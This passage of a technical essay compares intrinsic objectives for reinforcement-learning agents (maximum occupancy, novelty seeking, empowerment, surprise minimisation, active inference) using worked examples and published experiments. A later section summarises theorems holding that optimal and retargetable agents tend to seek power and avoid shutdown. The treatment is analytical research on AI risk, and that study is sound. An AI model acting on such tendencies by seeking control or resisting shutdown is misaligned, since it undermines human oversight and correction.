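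An MOP agent's behavior varies much less when its energy runs low. With five units left, the agent in the four rooms went to the food with little or no variation and, once there, considered only staying. The mouse ran from the cat when well fed, but risked capture to reach the food when close to starving. Someone who saw either agent only when it was hungry would reasonably conclude that its goal was to eat.

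The agent's behaviour varies most when it is well fed and out of immediate danger. In the preprint of their article, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call its behaviour then "lively and somewhat risky", giving the example of the cart approaching the ends of its track. An action that slightly raises the chance of death loses only a little value, so under the softmax the agent still takes it fairly often.

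An MOP agent is therefore neither stable nor reliably low-risk. A survival agent with no random actions does at least as well on discounted time alive, because it maximises exactly that. The experiments matched the two agents' lifespans by adding random actions that made the survival agent worse at surviving, so the match does not show that MOP is as safe for the agent as caution would be. The four-room environment was forgiving enough that the survival agent could act at random on almost half its steps without dying sooner than the MOP agent. In the cat-and-mouse game, it could do so on only about one step in sixteen.

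### Novelty seeking

Novelty seeking can also keep agents moving. It rewards an agent for encountering events it predicted badly or states it has rarely visited. These rewards depend on the agent's past experience, so they shrink as it learns. A common bonus for rare states is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits so far, which falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. In a small world that never changes, the agent eventually has almost no novelty left to find.

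The variety in MOP behaviour does not fade in this way, because the best MOP policy remains random however well the agent knows its environment. An agent that simply maximises a fixed reward always has at least one best policy without randomness, so its variety can disappear once it has finished learning. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues see the same persistence in animals. Mice make occasional random choices in simple tasks even after long training, and adult male songbirds vary their song more when alone than when courting a female. The songbirds fit MOP well, since they vary most when mistakes matter least. But practice could also explain why a bird varies its song when alone, and we can't infer from either example what an artificial agent with a different objective would do.

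A novelty seeker can also get stuck. Suppose an agent rewarded for prediction errors finds a television showing random static, with a million equally likely images. Each image carries about 20 bits of surprise however long the agent watches, while the rest of the house becomes familiar and stops giving reward. The agent therefore settles in front of the screen, which is known as the noisy-television problem. It is stable in the sense used here because it hardly ever leaves one spot, even though its objective rewards the unexpected. Rewarding information gain instead avoids this problem, at least once the agent has learned that the images are random, because watching them then teaches it nothing more.

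MOP agents can fall into a version of this trap if β is above zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that every action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell or left it in place. In the middle of the room, each action has nine equally likely outcomes, so the state entropy is 2.2 nats. With β = 0.3, this adds 0.66 nats per step to what the agent gets from its action entropy. The agent spent more time in the noisy room as β rose.

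The agent spent less time in the noise as γ rose. An agent that can't control where it goes can't reliably reach food, and starving ends all future variety. A low γ gives distant starvation little weight, so a short-sighted agent can stay in the noise while a far-sighted one leaves. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength of the theory, since people also prefer noisy televisions under some conditions. But because MOP agents seek noise under some choices of β and γ and avoid it under others, we can't predict which they will do without knowing the settings.

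Seeking noise can be dangerous. In a variant of the pole-balancing problem, the agent's pushes sometimes failed on the right half of the track. Agents with β = 0 avoided that side more as failures became more common. Agents with β = 1 were drawn to it. The attraction was strongest at an intermediate failure rate, because a push that always fails is as predictable as one that always works. At some settings, spending more time on the noisy side significantly shortened the agent's life.

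### Predictive information and homeokinesis

Robotics researchers had earlier looked for objectives that would keep a robot active without making it erratic. In *Predictive Information and Explorative Behavior of Autonomous Robots* (2008), Nihat Ay and colleagues studied one such objective, the mutual information between a robot's past and future sensor readings. A parked robot in a still room scores zero because its readings never vary, so there is no uncertainty about the future for its past readings to reduce. A robot with random readings also scores close to zero, because its past readings do not help predict future ones. A robot scores well when its readings are varied but predictable, which it can achieve by driving around and responding to obstacles.

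Homeokinesis, which Ralf Der and Georg Martius develop in *The Playful Machine* (2012), is another way to get a robot moving. The robot uses a model of its own movements to work out earlier sensor readings from later ones, and adjusts its controller to reduce the error. As a robot comes to rest, many different starting points lead to the same final state, so the later readings give little information about the earlier ones and the error is large. Reducing the error therefore makes rest unstable. This complicates the idea that agents which reduce prediction errors will settle down, because staying still makes later readings easy to predict but earlier ones hard to reconstruct.

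### Whether the variety is built in

An obvious objection to the MOP experiments is that they assume their conclusion. The agent earns its score by varying its actions, so its actions should be expected to vary. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that, when β is zero, their objective is identical to that of maximum entropy reinforcement learning with the task reward set to zero. That method normally uses entropy to help an agent explore while it pursues a reward.

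They reply that the variety may be built in, but the apparent goals are not. The objective has no term for food, cats or falling over, yet the agents find food, avoid the cat and stay on their feet. To show this, they compared two agents in the four rooms. The first was rewarded for both food and action entropy, and ate less often as the weight on entropy rose. The second, an ordinary MOP agent with no reward for food, ate less often as the amount of energy it could store grew. The two curves look much alike. Limiting how much energy an agent can store therefore has an effect similar to rewarding it for eating.

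A second comparison shows that a reward for randomness does not produce this behaviour by itself. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues considered an agent that scores its action entropy minus the logarithm of the number of actions available, so it aims to be as random as its current options allow. Its best score is ln 9 − ln 9 = 0 when it has nine moves, and ln 1 − ln 1 = 0 when it is dead and can only stay where it is. The agent has no reason to prefer life to death, so it wanders at random and soon dies. An MOP agent can score 2.2 nats per step when it has nine moves, but scores 0 when dead. It looks purposeful because it prefers situations with more options, now and later.

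This is a good answer to the charge that MOP's results are trivial. It is a weaker argument for the claim that agents without a task keep moving, because the movement still comes from the objective the designer chose, just as choosing surprise minimisation produces an agent that settles. The experiments show how an agent with the MOP objective behaves, but not whether an agent with no assigned task would behave like it or like one that minimises surprise.

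How much an MOP agent moves also depends on which actions the designer counts as available. In the four rooms, an agent next to a wall cannot choose to walk into it, so it has fewer options there and tends to prefer open space. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the agent nine actions in every living state, its behaviour changed. As an extreme case, suppose an agent that never runs out of energy is in a sealed cell with nine buttons that do nothing. With β = 0, pressing the buttons at random gives it 2.2 nats per step, the same as roaming an open field with nine directions available. The agent would have no reason to leave, although nothing it did in the cell would affect what happened next.

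## The view that agents seek control

In the sealed cell, an MOP agent gains 2.2 nats per step from nine buttons that do nothing. An agent that maximises empowerment gains nothing from them, because pressing them has no effect on what happens later, so it would have good reason to leave if it found a way out. Agents with unknown goals may also seek control as a means to those goals, but the argument for that uses different mathematics and can lead to a different prediction about where the agent settles.

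### Empowerment as channel capacity

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, borrowing an idea from the theory of communication. They treated the agent's actions as the input to a channel and its later state as the output. The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry when the sender chooses the inputs as well as possible. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, give the original definition for a sequence of H actions from state s:

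E(s) = max I(A₀, …, A_{H−1}; S_H | S₀ = s)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on the possible action sequences. Empowerment therefore depends on the state, the available actions and how the environment responds, but not on what the agent actually does.

When every action has a certain outcome, the action sequence determines the final state. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the final state, which is highest when all reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is the logarithm of their number. On the five-by-five board from earlier, ignoring food and energy, an agent that can move in four directions or stay where it is has this much empowerment:

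| Steps ahead | In a corner | In the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits |
| 4 | 15 cells, 3.91 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |
| 8 | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |

An agent that looks one or four steps ahead prefers the centre, but one that looks eight steps ahead has no preference, because it can reach the whole board from anywhere. The choice of horizon can therefore determine whether the agent moves at all. Turner and colleagues object to this dependence, and give a small environment in which empowerment keeps changing depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even. But a dead agent can reach only one state, so its empowerment is log 1 = 0 at any horizon.

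Unreliable actions carry less information. Suppose pressing a switch opens a door half the time, and the door never opens by itself. A reliable switch would give the agent 1 bit of empowerment, but this one gives 0.32 bits. Ji and colleagues use this calculation in a proof. It also shows why the definition needs a maximum, because the agent transmits only 0.31 bits if it presses the switch half the time, and reaches 0.32 only if it presses two times in five.

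### Control available and control used

Ji and colleagues use the example of a hiker at the top of a mountain, who could take any of several trails down, to separate two quantities that researchers often confuse. Potential empowerment is the control available from a state, as defined above. Effective empowerment is the control an agent exercises from that state under a particular set of policies. If an agent has four working buttons and uses all of them equally often, its effective empowerment is 2 bits. If it uses only two of them, equally often, its effective empowerment drops to 1 bit, but its potential empowerment is still 2 bits.

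An agent that maximises potential empowerment receives it as a reward at each step. If the agent is sufficiently far-sighted, it will go to the state that offers the most control and stay there if it can, which makes it stable in the sense used here. An agent that maximises effective empowerment will instead use the options that state offers and move on to other states. Researchers call both agents "empowered", although the second may not be stable.

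Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent rewarded for its influence over the next state can stay in a fairly small area, constantly switching between the many states within reach.

The original definition is also open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. This can understate the control of an agent that adjusts to what it observes. A closed-loop version lets the agent choose among policies that react to observations. Suppose each of the four buttons is labelled with its room, and the rooms and labels are shuffled together at random just before the agent presses. A plan to press the third button leads to a random room, so open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. A policy of pressing whichever button is labelled "kitchen" always leads to the kitchen. With one such policy for each room, closed-loop empowerment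 is 2 bits.

### Estimating control from skills

Calculating empowerment exactly requires finding the best distribution over actions for every state the agent might visit, which is practical only in small environments. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by having the agent learn skills. A skill is a reactive policy that the agent selects with a random vector, z, and follows to the end of the episode. A state offers a lot of control if the agent has many skills there with clearly different results.

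The method trains two policies together:

1. The potential policy acts for the first 100 steps of an episode and brings the agent to some state s₀.
2. The agent draws a skill z at random, and the skill policy follows it for the remaining steps.
3. A classifier learns to guess z from s₀ and a state that the agent reached later.
4. The skill policy earns a reward of log q(z | s₀, s₊)/p(z), where q is the probability the classifier gives to the correct skill after seeing the later state s₊, and p is the probability of drawing that skill.
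5. The average value of eight randomly drawn skills from a state serves as the estimate of its potential empowerment, and the potential policy earns that estimate as its reward.

With four equally likely skills, the reward is log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits when the classifier is certain of the right one and 0 when it can do no better than chance. The agent therefore learns skills with recognisable results, then learns to go where it has the most such skills.

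In theory the estimate can't exceed the true potential empowerment, but this guarantee assumes conditions that neural networks meet only approximately. The estimate also depends on what the agent has learned to do, so it will be low at a piano if the agent has never practised there. When the researchers trained the two policies separately, both from the usual starting position, the agent still learned useful skills there, but the potential policy no longer reliably found good positions.

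### Gathering materials in Craftax-Classic

Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in the style of *Minecraft*. The player collects materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights enemies, and the game records 22 achievements. After a billion steps of training with no reward for achievements, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of them per run. The best earlier method based on intrinsic motivation had reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training, according to figures Ji and colleagues took from a previous paper.

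As the potential policy gathered wood, saplings and other materials, the estimated empowerment rose. The skills then used those resources for tools, mining and building. In one run, the agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables as a shelter from enemies. It also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Ji and colleagues compared this agent with one trained on a survival reward, which learned to stay alive but not to craft more complex objects.

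The building, tool-making and survival examples each come from a single run. Selected images from the other four runs also show the agent placing objects in the world, so the first run was not a fluke. But selected examples don't show how often an agent builds a shelter or how much longer it lives as a result.

The designers also strongly influenced what the agent gathered. They defined empowerment over only the 12 inventory features, although the policies could see the full observation of 1,345 numbers. They excluded health because an agent that sought control over it might learn skills for lowering it. Many achievements involve collecting or making items, so seeking control over the inventory leads the agent towards them. Some of the agent's lead over earlier methods may come from this choice.

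An agent that unlocks more achievements is not necessarily better at maximising empowerment. Ji and colleagues' estimate of empowerment needs a term that discourages exploration. They left this term out for the first 30 per cent of training, then phased it in. When they left it out throughout, the agent unlocked more than nine achievements, but its reward no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. When they included it from the start, the agent unlocked far fewer. The results show that seeking control can lead an agent to gather materials, but the agent with the highest score was pursuing a slightly different objective.

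### Taking up a position and staying there

The researchers also ran the method on a robotic gripper and a simulated four-legged robot called an ant, which walks around a closed arena containing a ball. When they defined empowerment over all 42 measurements of the ant and ball, the potential policy moved the ant to the middle of the arena and kept it there. The skills then took it from there to different parts of the arena. When they used only the ball's position, the potential policy moved the ant to the ball, and the skills made it kick and dribble the ball in different directions.

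The gripper began at the edge of a play area with three blocks in one corner. Its empowerment covered only the blocks' positions. The potential policy moved the gripper behind the blocks, within easy reach of them, and held it there. The skills knocked the blocks in different directions.

These agents settled, as the first view predicts, but for a different reason. A surprise minimiser stays where little will happen, while the potential policy stays where the agent could make many different things happen. Someone who saw only the motionless gripper could not tell which of the two objectives the agent had. The tests do not show how long an agent would hold its position, because the skill policy always took over after 100 steps.

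Two earlier methods for maximising open-loop empowerment did much worse. With both, the ant mostly stayed near its starting point. With one, it sometimes reached the ball but then kicked it into a corner, where the ant should have less control over it. The gripper disturbed the blocks without staying close to them. Ji and colleagues had to write or adapt much of the code for both methods because no complete public version existed. Better implementations might therefore narrow the gap.

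### What maximising empowerment does in theory

The pull towards the middle of the arena is an instance of a general result. Ji and colleagues prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that potential empowerment measures how far apart an agent's possible futures are. Each policy from a state s gives a distribution p of where the agent will be at a random later time. The theorem concerns a single compromise distribution q that lies as close as possible to all of these:

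E(s) = min_q max_p D[p ‖ q]

Empowerment equals the distance from the best compromise to the futures furthest from it, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which free energy also uses. Suppose an agent can go straight to any of four rooms and stay there. Ignoring the short time it spends at its starting point, the best compromise gives each room a probability of 1/4, and each certain outcome is log₂ 4 = 2 bits away. A state with high empowerment is central in the sense that very different outcomes are still open from it, wherever it is on a map.

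In one small grid world, the agent starts in a hallway with a key at the far end, and it can enter some areas only while holding the key. An agent that maximised potential empowerment fetched the key first and then went to the middle of the room. In another grid world, a wall with a narrow opening divides the grid in two. When the agent looked only a short way ahead, with γ = 0.5, the opening and the middle of each half all had high empowerment. At γ = 0.95, the opening stood out as the area of high empowerment. A far-sighted agent would therefore tend to wait in the opening, where anyone else crossing between the halves would need to pass.

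Having many options should help an agent that receives a task later. Ji and colleagues prove this for environments with a finite number of states. They assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, and that the agent then picks the skill that earns the most reward. The agent's expected reward is at least about half the mutual information between skills and later states, measured in nats. For four perfectly distinguishable skills, the mutual information is 1.39 nats, so the expected reward is at least about 0.69.

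This result gives a lower bound but does not rank states. The same paper describes one state from which the agent can reliably reach either of two outcomes, and another from which it can aim at any of three but sometimes reaches the wrong one. The first state has more empowerment, but the second leaves the agent better prepared for an unknown reward. The guarantee can fail when some rewards are more likely than others, because the agent may gain control over things irrelevant to the task.

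A larger problem arises when states form a continuum. A robot that can hold one finger in any of a million distinguishable positions within a millimetre has about 20 bits of empowerment, while a robot that can go to any of a thousand rooms has only about 10. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can grow without limit even when all the agent's futures fit inside an arbitrarily small region. If nearby positions are worth nearly the same, control within such a region is useless for almost any task.

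In one variant of the experiments in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, the classifier learned to recognise skills from tiny movements, and the ant got a high score while barely leaving its starting point. To prevent this in the ant and block tasks, the researchers added random noise to the states before passing them to the classifier, so that only larger differences counted. An agent that seeks control might therefore cross the arena or barely move, depending on how finely its designer measures the result.

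### Why control helps with most goals

An agent does not need an objective like empowerment to seek control. Money, tools and freedom of movement are useful for many purposes, so an agent with almost any purpose might acquire them. Turner and colleagues turn this familiar idea into a theorem about optimal policies. Their measure of control, which they write as POWER, is the average return an agent could get from a state across a range of possible goals:

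POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn from a distribution, and V*_R(s) is the best discounted return the agent could get from s under that reward. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor in front turns the remaining return into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a state it can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can move straight to either of two states and stay there can choose the better of two draws, so its POWER is 2/3. With three such states, POWER is 3/4. Empowerment in these three cases is 0, 1 and 1.58 bits. Unlike empowerment, POWER is not zero for a dead agent, because in this theory death is another state whose reward could be high or low.

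POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution is to be switched off, the switched-off state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues use symmetry to get a result that doesn't depend on one distribution. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and we can match each state on the left with a state on the right so that everything the agent could do on the left has a counterpart on the right. The futures on the right then contain a copy of those on the left. The result also requires that the agent have no other way to reach any of these states.

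Whenever a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matched states makes right strictly better. So for any starting reward function and any discount factor, going right is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as going left. If the right side also offers a worthwhile future with no counterpart on the left, then for some starting reward functions going right is optimal for strictly more rearrangements.

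*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with the video game *Pac-Man*. Suppose a ghost can kill Pac-Man now, or he can escape and end the game with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so escaping is the better choice under twice as many assignments as dying.

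Turner and colleagues derive a similar result about shutdown for agents that maximize their long-run average reward. An agent that has been switched off stays in that state, while a running agent can usually reach many states where it could stay. Most rearrangements of the rewards make one of those other states the best place to end up, so optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. These policies may still be risky. In *Pac-Man*, the outcomes available after dodging the first ghost include other ways for the game to end later.

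The definition of POWER does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. In one of their examples, an agent can go north to a junction that leads to three final states, or north-east to a junction that leads to two of them. The northern junction has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But north-east is the quicker way to two of the three final states, so with independent random rewards, going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3. An agent with a fixed destination may have no use for the extra options.

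### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues say their theorems don't prove that a highly intelligent AI would seek power. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely. Real environments are usually only partly observable, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Irregular randomness can also break the symmetry that some of the results require.

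An agent can't use options it hasn't found. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person therefore has the power to win. They define a second version of POWER that replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. By this measure, a place with two obvious exits can offer more control than a place with one obvious exit and two that the agent will never find. The skill-based estimate of empowerment makes much the same adjustment.

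Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent is optimal and ask only whether changing its settings would change its choices. They call a decision procedure "retargetable" from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed rearrangement of its settings turns every choice from the first set into a choice from the second. If n such rearrangements always produce different settings, at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. For example, on the opening move of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can go down or take one of four other actions. If an agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many arrangements of the rewards lead it to take one of the other four actions as to go down.

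An agent can be retargetable without wanting anything. A procedure that picks uniformly among Pac-Man's three endings survives two times in three, so it counts as tending to seek power. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always picks the ghost, because that procedure is not retargetable. How often a random procedure survives also depends on whether it chooses among endings or moves. If Pac-Man instead picks at random between moving left into the ghost and moving right, he dies half the time. The random walker in the four-room world also chose among moves, and it soon starved.

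A reward function is an input to training and may not match the goal that the trained agent pursues. Turner and Tadepalli accept this, and apply their definition of retargetability to the training process as a whole. They ask whether rearranging the reward would make training produce agents that choose different outcomes. They don't need to identify the agent's goal to answer this, but someone still has to show that a given training process is retargetable. They speculate that more capable learning methods will be more retargetable, because a general system is useful when people can direct it towards many tasks.

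Critics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker suspect that people who worry about power-seeking machines are attributing human drives to them. The symmetry argument answers this objection because it relies only on the structure of the environment and does not assume that agents are ambitious or fear death.

It is less effective against the objection that designers do not pick goals at random. The theorem gives every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, including many that no designer would write down. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the difficulty of design and doesn't follow from the theorem. Thorstad's bank example raises a similar difficulty. His values rule out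 robbery, and so do some reward functions. The theorem gives these the same weight as versions that instead forbid something arbitrary, such as standing in a particular doorway, but people and training processes do not produce both kinds equally often.

### What the theorems imply without a task

The counting argument doesn't help predict what an agent will do if its reward is zero in every state, because rearranging zeros changes nothing. It also adds little when the agent's intrinsic objective is known, because one can study the behaviour that objective produces directly. Swapping the rewards of two states would also change such an objective, since an MOP agent's reward depends on its own policy, and a state's potential empowerment is fixed by the environment and the available actions. The argument is most useful when an agent has acquired a goal that nobody specified or can identify. A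 reasonable first guess is then that the agent will seek control, but one should revise that guess on learning anything about how the agent got its goal.

An agent that seeks control as a means to a goal will give it up when that serves the goal. Suppose an agent stands at a junction with three rooms whose doors lock behind anyone who enters. It can wait at the junction as long as it likes or enter one of the rooms. These four possible outcomes give the junction 2 bits of empowerment, while each room offers none. An agent that maximises potential empowerment stays at the junction forever. A patient agent with a hidden goal that favours one of the rooms enters that room, even though it will have no further choices.

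## Whether the objective or the environment decides

Suppose the agent at the junction can no longer wait. It must enter one of three rooms and stay there for good, and the rooms now differ in what they offer:

- The closet gives the agent one action. Nothing in it changes and nothing can hurt the agent.
- The noisy hall has four spots and gives the agent four actions, but whichever action it picks, it lands on one of the four spots at random.
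- The workshop also has four spots and four actions. Each action takes the agent to a different spot, but at every step the agent has a 1 per cent chance of dying.

A room's value is the agent's score per step times the discounted number of steps it can expect to live. With a discount factor of 0.99, that number is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in the closet and the hall. In the workshop, the agent survives each step with probability 0.99, so each step counts for 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the one before, and the number is 1/(1 − 0.9801) = 50.3.

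The score per step depends on the objective. In the closet, the agent always knows what comes next, so its surprise is 0. In the hall, it is equally likely to land in any of four spots, so its surprise is ln 4 = 1.386 nats. In the workshop, the agent knows where its action leads and is uncertain only about whether it will die, which has probability 0.01, so its average surprise is −0.01 ln 0.01 − 0.99 ln 0.99 = 0.056 nats. Action entropy is 0 with one action and 1.386 nats with four actions used equally often. One-step empowerment is 0 in both the closet, where the agent has no choice, and the hall, where its choice makes no difference. In the workshop, the action transmits 2 bits unless the agent dies, so empowerment is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 bits.

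| | Closet | Noisy hall | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-state surprise (discounted total, nats) | 0 | 138.6 | 2.8 |
| Action entropy (discounted total, nats) | 0 | 138.6 | 69.7 |
| Empowerment (bits per step) | 0 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Survival reward (discounted total) | 100 | 100 | 50.3 |

A surprise minimiser chooses the closet, an MOP agent chooses the hall and an agent that maximises empowerment chooses the workshop. An agent with the survival reward avoids the workshop but has no preference between the other two. Since all four face the same rooms, the objective alone accounts for the difference.

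### How firm the three choices are

The empowerment agent's choice is the hardest to change. It would choose the workshop at any risk short of certain death, because even a 99 per cent chance of dying at each step leaves it 0.02 bits of empowerment, which is more than the other rooms offer.

The MOP agent rejects the workshop only because of the risk. If the workshop were safe, it would be worth as much as the hall. The agent's preference for the hall is stronger when it looks further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, the hall is worth 13.9 nats and the workshop 12.7, and under the softmax rule the agent enters the workshop about 26 per cent of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would do so less than once in 10^29 attempts. Adding state entropy with a weight of 1 raises the hall's value to 277.3 nats and the workshop's only to 72.5. With a weight of −1, the hall's value falls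 to 0 and the workshop's to 66.8, so the agent chooses the workshop.

The surprise minimiser's choice depends on what the designer compares each new state with. In the table, this is the agent's prediction given its latest action, but the agent that Berseth and colleagues built uses its record of past states. An agent like theirs could repeat one action in the workshop and keep seeing the same spot, so it would find the workshop almost as predictable as the closet for as long as it lived.

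An active inference agent might not choose the closet. Suppose it can always see where it is, prefers the nine spots in the three rooms equally, and has almost no preference for being dead. Its expected free energy per step is ln 9 = 2.20 nats in the closet and ln 9 − ln 4 = 0.81 in the hall. The hall's lower score is better because four equally likely spots are closer to the even spread the agent prefers. The workshop scores worse than the closet because of the risk of death. If the designer puts 80 per cent of the preference on the closet and divides the rest equally among the other eight spots, the closet scores 0.22 and the hall 2.30, so the agent chooses the closet.

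Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues illustrate MOP with similar choices between rooms. In one example, the first room allows more actions and more varied outcomes, but only the second has reliable food. An MOP agent might choose the second room, because eating there lets it keep acting for longer.

### MOP, empowerment and active inference in the same worlds

Two sets of simulations compare these agents directly. Moreno-Bote's group, which developed MOP, ran both and chose the settings for the rival agents.

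Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested an empowerment agent in the four-room world and on the cart with a pole. At every step, the agent calculated the empowerment of each state it could move to and chose the highest. In the four rooms it looked five steps ahead, which with nine actions gives 59,049 action sequences from every state. When it had plenty of energy, it went to the middle of a room, where it had many cells within reach. When its energy ran low, it went to the food. It kept alternating between these two places and visited only a small part of the map.

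With the pole, the empowerment agent looked 0.6 seconds ahead, which covered three pushes of ten time steps each. It kept the pole nearly upright, because small pushes there can tip it either way and so lead to very different outcomes. An upright pole soon falls without correction, so the agent had to keep moving the cart. The agent's path was still highly predictable, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues attribute its slight randomness to errors in estimating empowerment.

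The active inference agent looked 200 steps ahead. In the four rooms, it preferred all states almost equally, but a slight extra preference for food was enough to make it settle at one food source. With the pole, it preferred all living states equally, and it too avoided large angles. The MOP agent, as before, used all four rooms and swung the pole from side to side.

A proof in the same article partly explains the difference between MOP and active inference. Expected free energy, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define it, has no action entropy term, so an active inference agent gains nothing by randomising. Its best policy always picks the best action, unless several tie, whereas an MOP agent's best policy keeps some randomness.

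A second result limits what these tests can show about active inference. If each action has only one possible outcome, the next state has no entropy, and the agent's score for a step is the logarithm of its preference for the state it reaches. If the agent also plans over an unlimited future with a discount factor and prefers all living states equally, it behaves exactly like an agent with the survival reward. The four rooms and the pole were both deterministic in these tests, so the pole test largely repeats the comparison between MOP and survival. A random environment would have brought in the preference for uncertain outcomes that active inference shares with MOP with state entropy. With that preference, both agents can end up in the noisy hall in the three-room example.

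### Two uncertain food sources

The five-by-five board that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used is a better test, because its food appears and disappears at random. At low precision, up to about 1, the active inference agent followed its best option only loosely. It visited both food corners in 80 to 85 per cent of episodes and typically covered 22 or 23 of the 25 cells, but at a precision of 0.5 it lived for an average of only 539 steps. As precision rose, it moved between the corners less often, and at 2.5 it visited the second corner in only 5 per cent of episodes. At 10, it spent 99.8 per cent of its time on one food source and lived for an average of 4,883 steps. Raising the precision was therefore enough to make the agent settle, with no change to the environment or its preferences.

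The MOP agent visited both corners in 94 per cent of episodes, and it crossed between them more often than the active inference agent did at any precision tested. At a precision of 0.8, where the two agents had comparable lifespans, the MOP agent made 13.3 trips per thousand steps and the active inference agent made 3.8. At the same precision, the MOP agent spent 26 per cent of its time standing on food and 42 per cent at least two steps from the nearest food, compared with 41 and 22 per cent for the active inference agent.

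This is good evidence that the two objectives lead to different behaviour even when the agents are about equally random and live about equally long. But the layout of the board encourages this difference. Standing on a corner shows the agent whether it has food, which removes one bit of ambiguity at each step. This benefit lasts because the food keeps changing. The corner that keeps the active inference agent fed therefore also gives it the clearest observations, so both parts of its objective favour staying there. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore broadly if the uncertainty were spread across a richer environment.

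The result also depends on the penalty for dying. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave zero energy a preference of one in a million, which implies a penalty of about 1,382, but they used 100. At 1,382, the active inference agent lived much longer than at 100 and used a much smaller part of the board. With no penalty, it rated being nearly dead above being well fed at precisions up to about 2.5. They chose 100 because it produced an agent that both survived and explored. If anything, this choice made the active inference agent move more like the MOP agent than its stated preferences implied, but a different penalty would also have changed the precision at which the two agents' lifespans matched.

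The empowerment agent found one food source and explored only the area around it. It planned only five steps ahead, so its behavior is weak evidence about agents that seek control over longer periods. The skill-based agents that Ji and colleagues trained looked much further ahead, and they crossed an arena to reach a ball or gathered materials for tools. The environments also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking further ahead, but it suggests that staying near one food source is not a general consequence of seeking control.

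Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose their MOP agent's discount factor and set its weight on state entropy to zero, though they describe MOP as having no parameter to tune. The agent does lack a precision setting. In the four-room world, a different weight on state entropy drew an MOP agent into the noisy room.

### Measuring how much an environment changes by itself

Much of the difference between agents in the same environment comes from their objectives. An experiment must keep the objective fixed and change the environment to measure how much the environment matters.

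Berseth and colleagues call an environment stable if an agent stays close to where it started unless it takes a coordinated series of actions. They call an environment unstable if disruptive events keep producing new situations even when the agent does nothing purposeful. A maze with fixed walls is stable, while *Tetris* is unstable because blocks keep falling.

They measure this with an entropy gap. For each environment, they estimate the entropy of the states that three agents visit: one that acts at random, one that minimises surprise and one that seeks novelty. They subtract the random agent's entropy from each of the other two and add the results. In a stable environment, the random agent already sees little variety, so the surprise minimiser can hardly reduce it while the novelty seeker can raise it a lot, and the gap is positive. In an unstable environment, the random agent already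 sees a lot of variety, so the surprise minimiser can reduce it more than the novelty seeker can raise it, and the gap is negative.

| Environment | Novelty seeker minus random | Surprise minimiser minus random | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | +11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| *Tetris* | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| *River Raid* | −5.5 | +5.8 | +0.3 |
| *Gravitar* | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| *Berzerk* | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

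*Tetris* and the Atari game *Berzerk* fit the distinction well. In *Tetris*, seeking novelty added almost nothing to the disorder the falling blocks already caused, while minimising surprise reduced it substantially. In *Berzerk*, the pattern was reversed. Berseth and colleagues therefore expected their agent to do well in *Tetris* and poorly in most Atari games.

A gap close to zero is less informative. In *Gravitar*, the two agents changed the entropy by large amounts in opposite directions, so their effects nearly cancelled out. In *River Raid*, each agent moved the entropy slightly in the wrong direction. Both gaps are small, but the agents' objectives clearly made a difference only in *Gravitar*. The two separate differences are therefore more useful than their sum.

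The gap is also hard to use for predicting behaviour in advance, because measuring it requires training the surprise minimiser and the novelty seeker first. The results depend on how well each agent learned. Berseth and colleagues based their estimates on three training runs per environment and deliberately chose unstable environments for their main experiments. The gap supports their explanation of why surprise minimisation worked in those environments, but it does not show how common such environments are.

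An agent that succeeds at minimising surprise can still be active when its entropy is low. In *Assault*, the trained agent hid on the left of the screen but was good at shooting ships. In *Carnival*, a shooting-gallery game, it reduced the number of moving objects. When the environment produces surprises, this kind of agent has a reason to act on their source.

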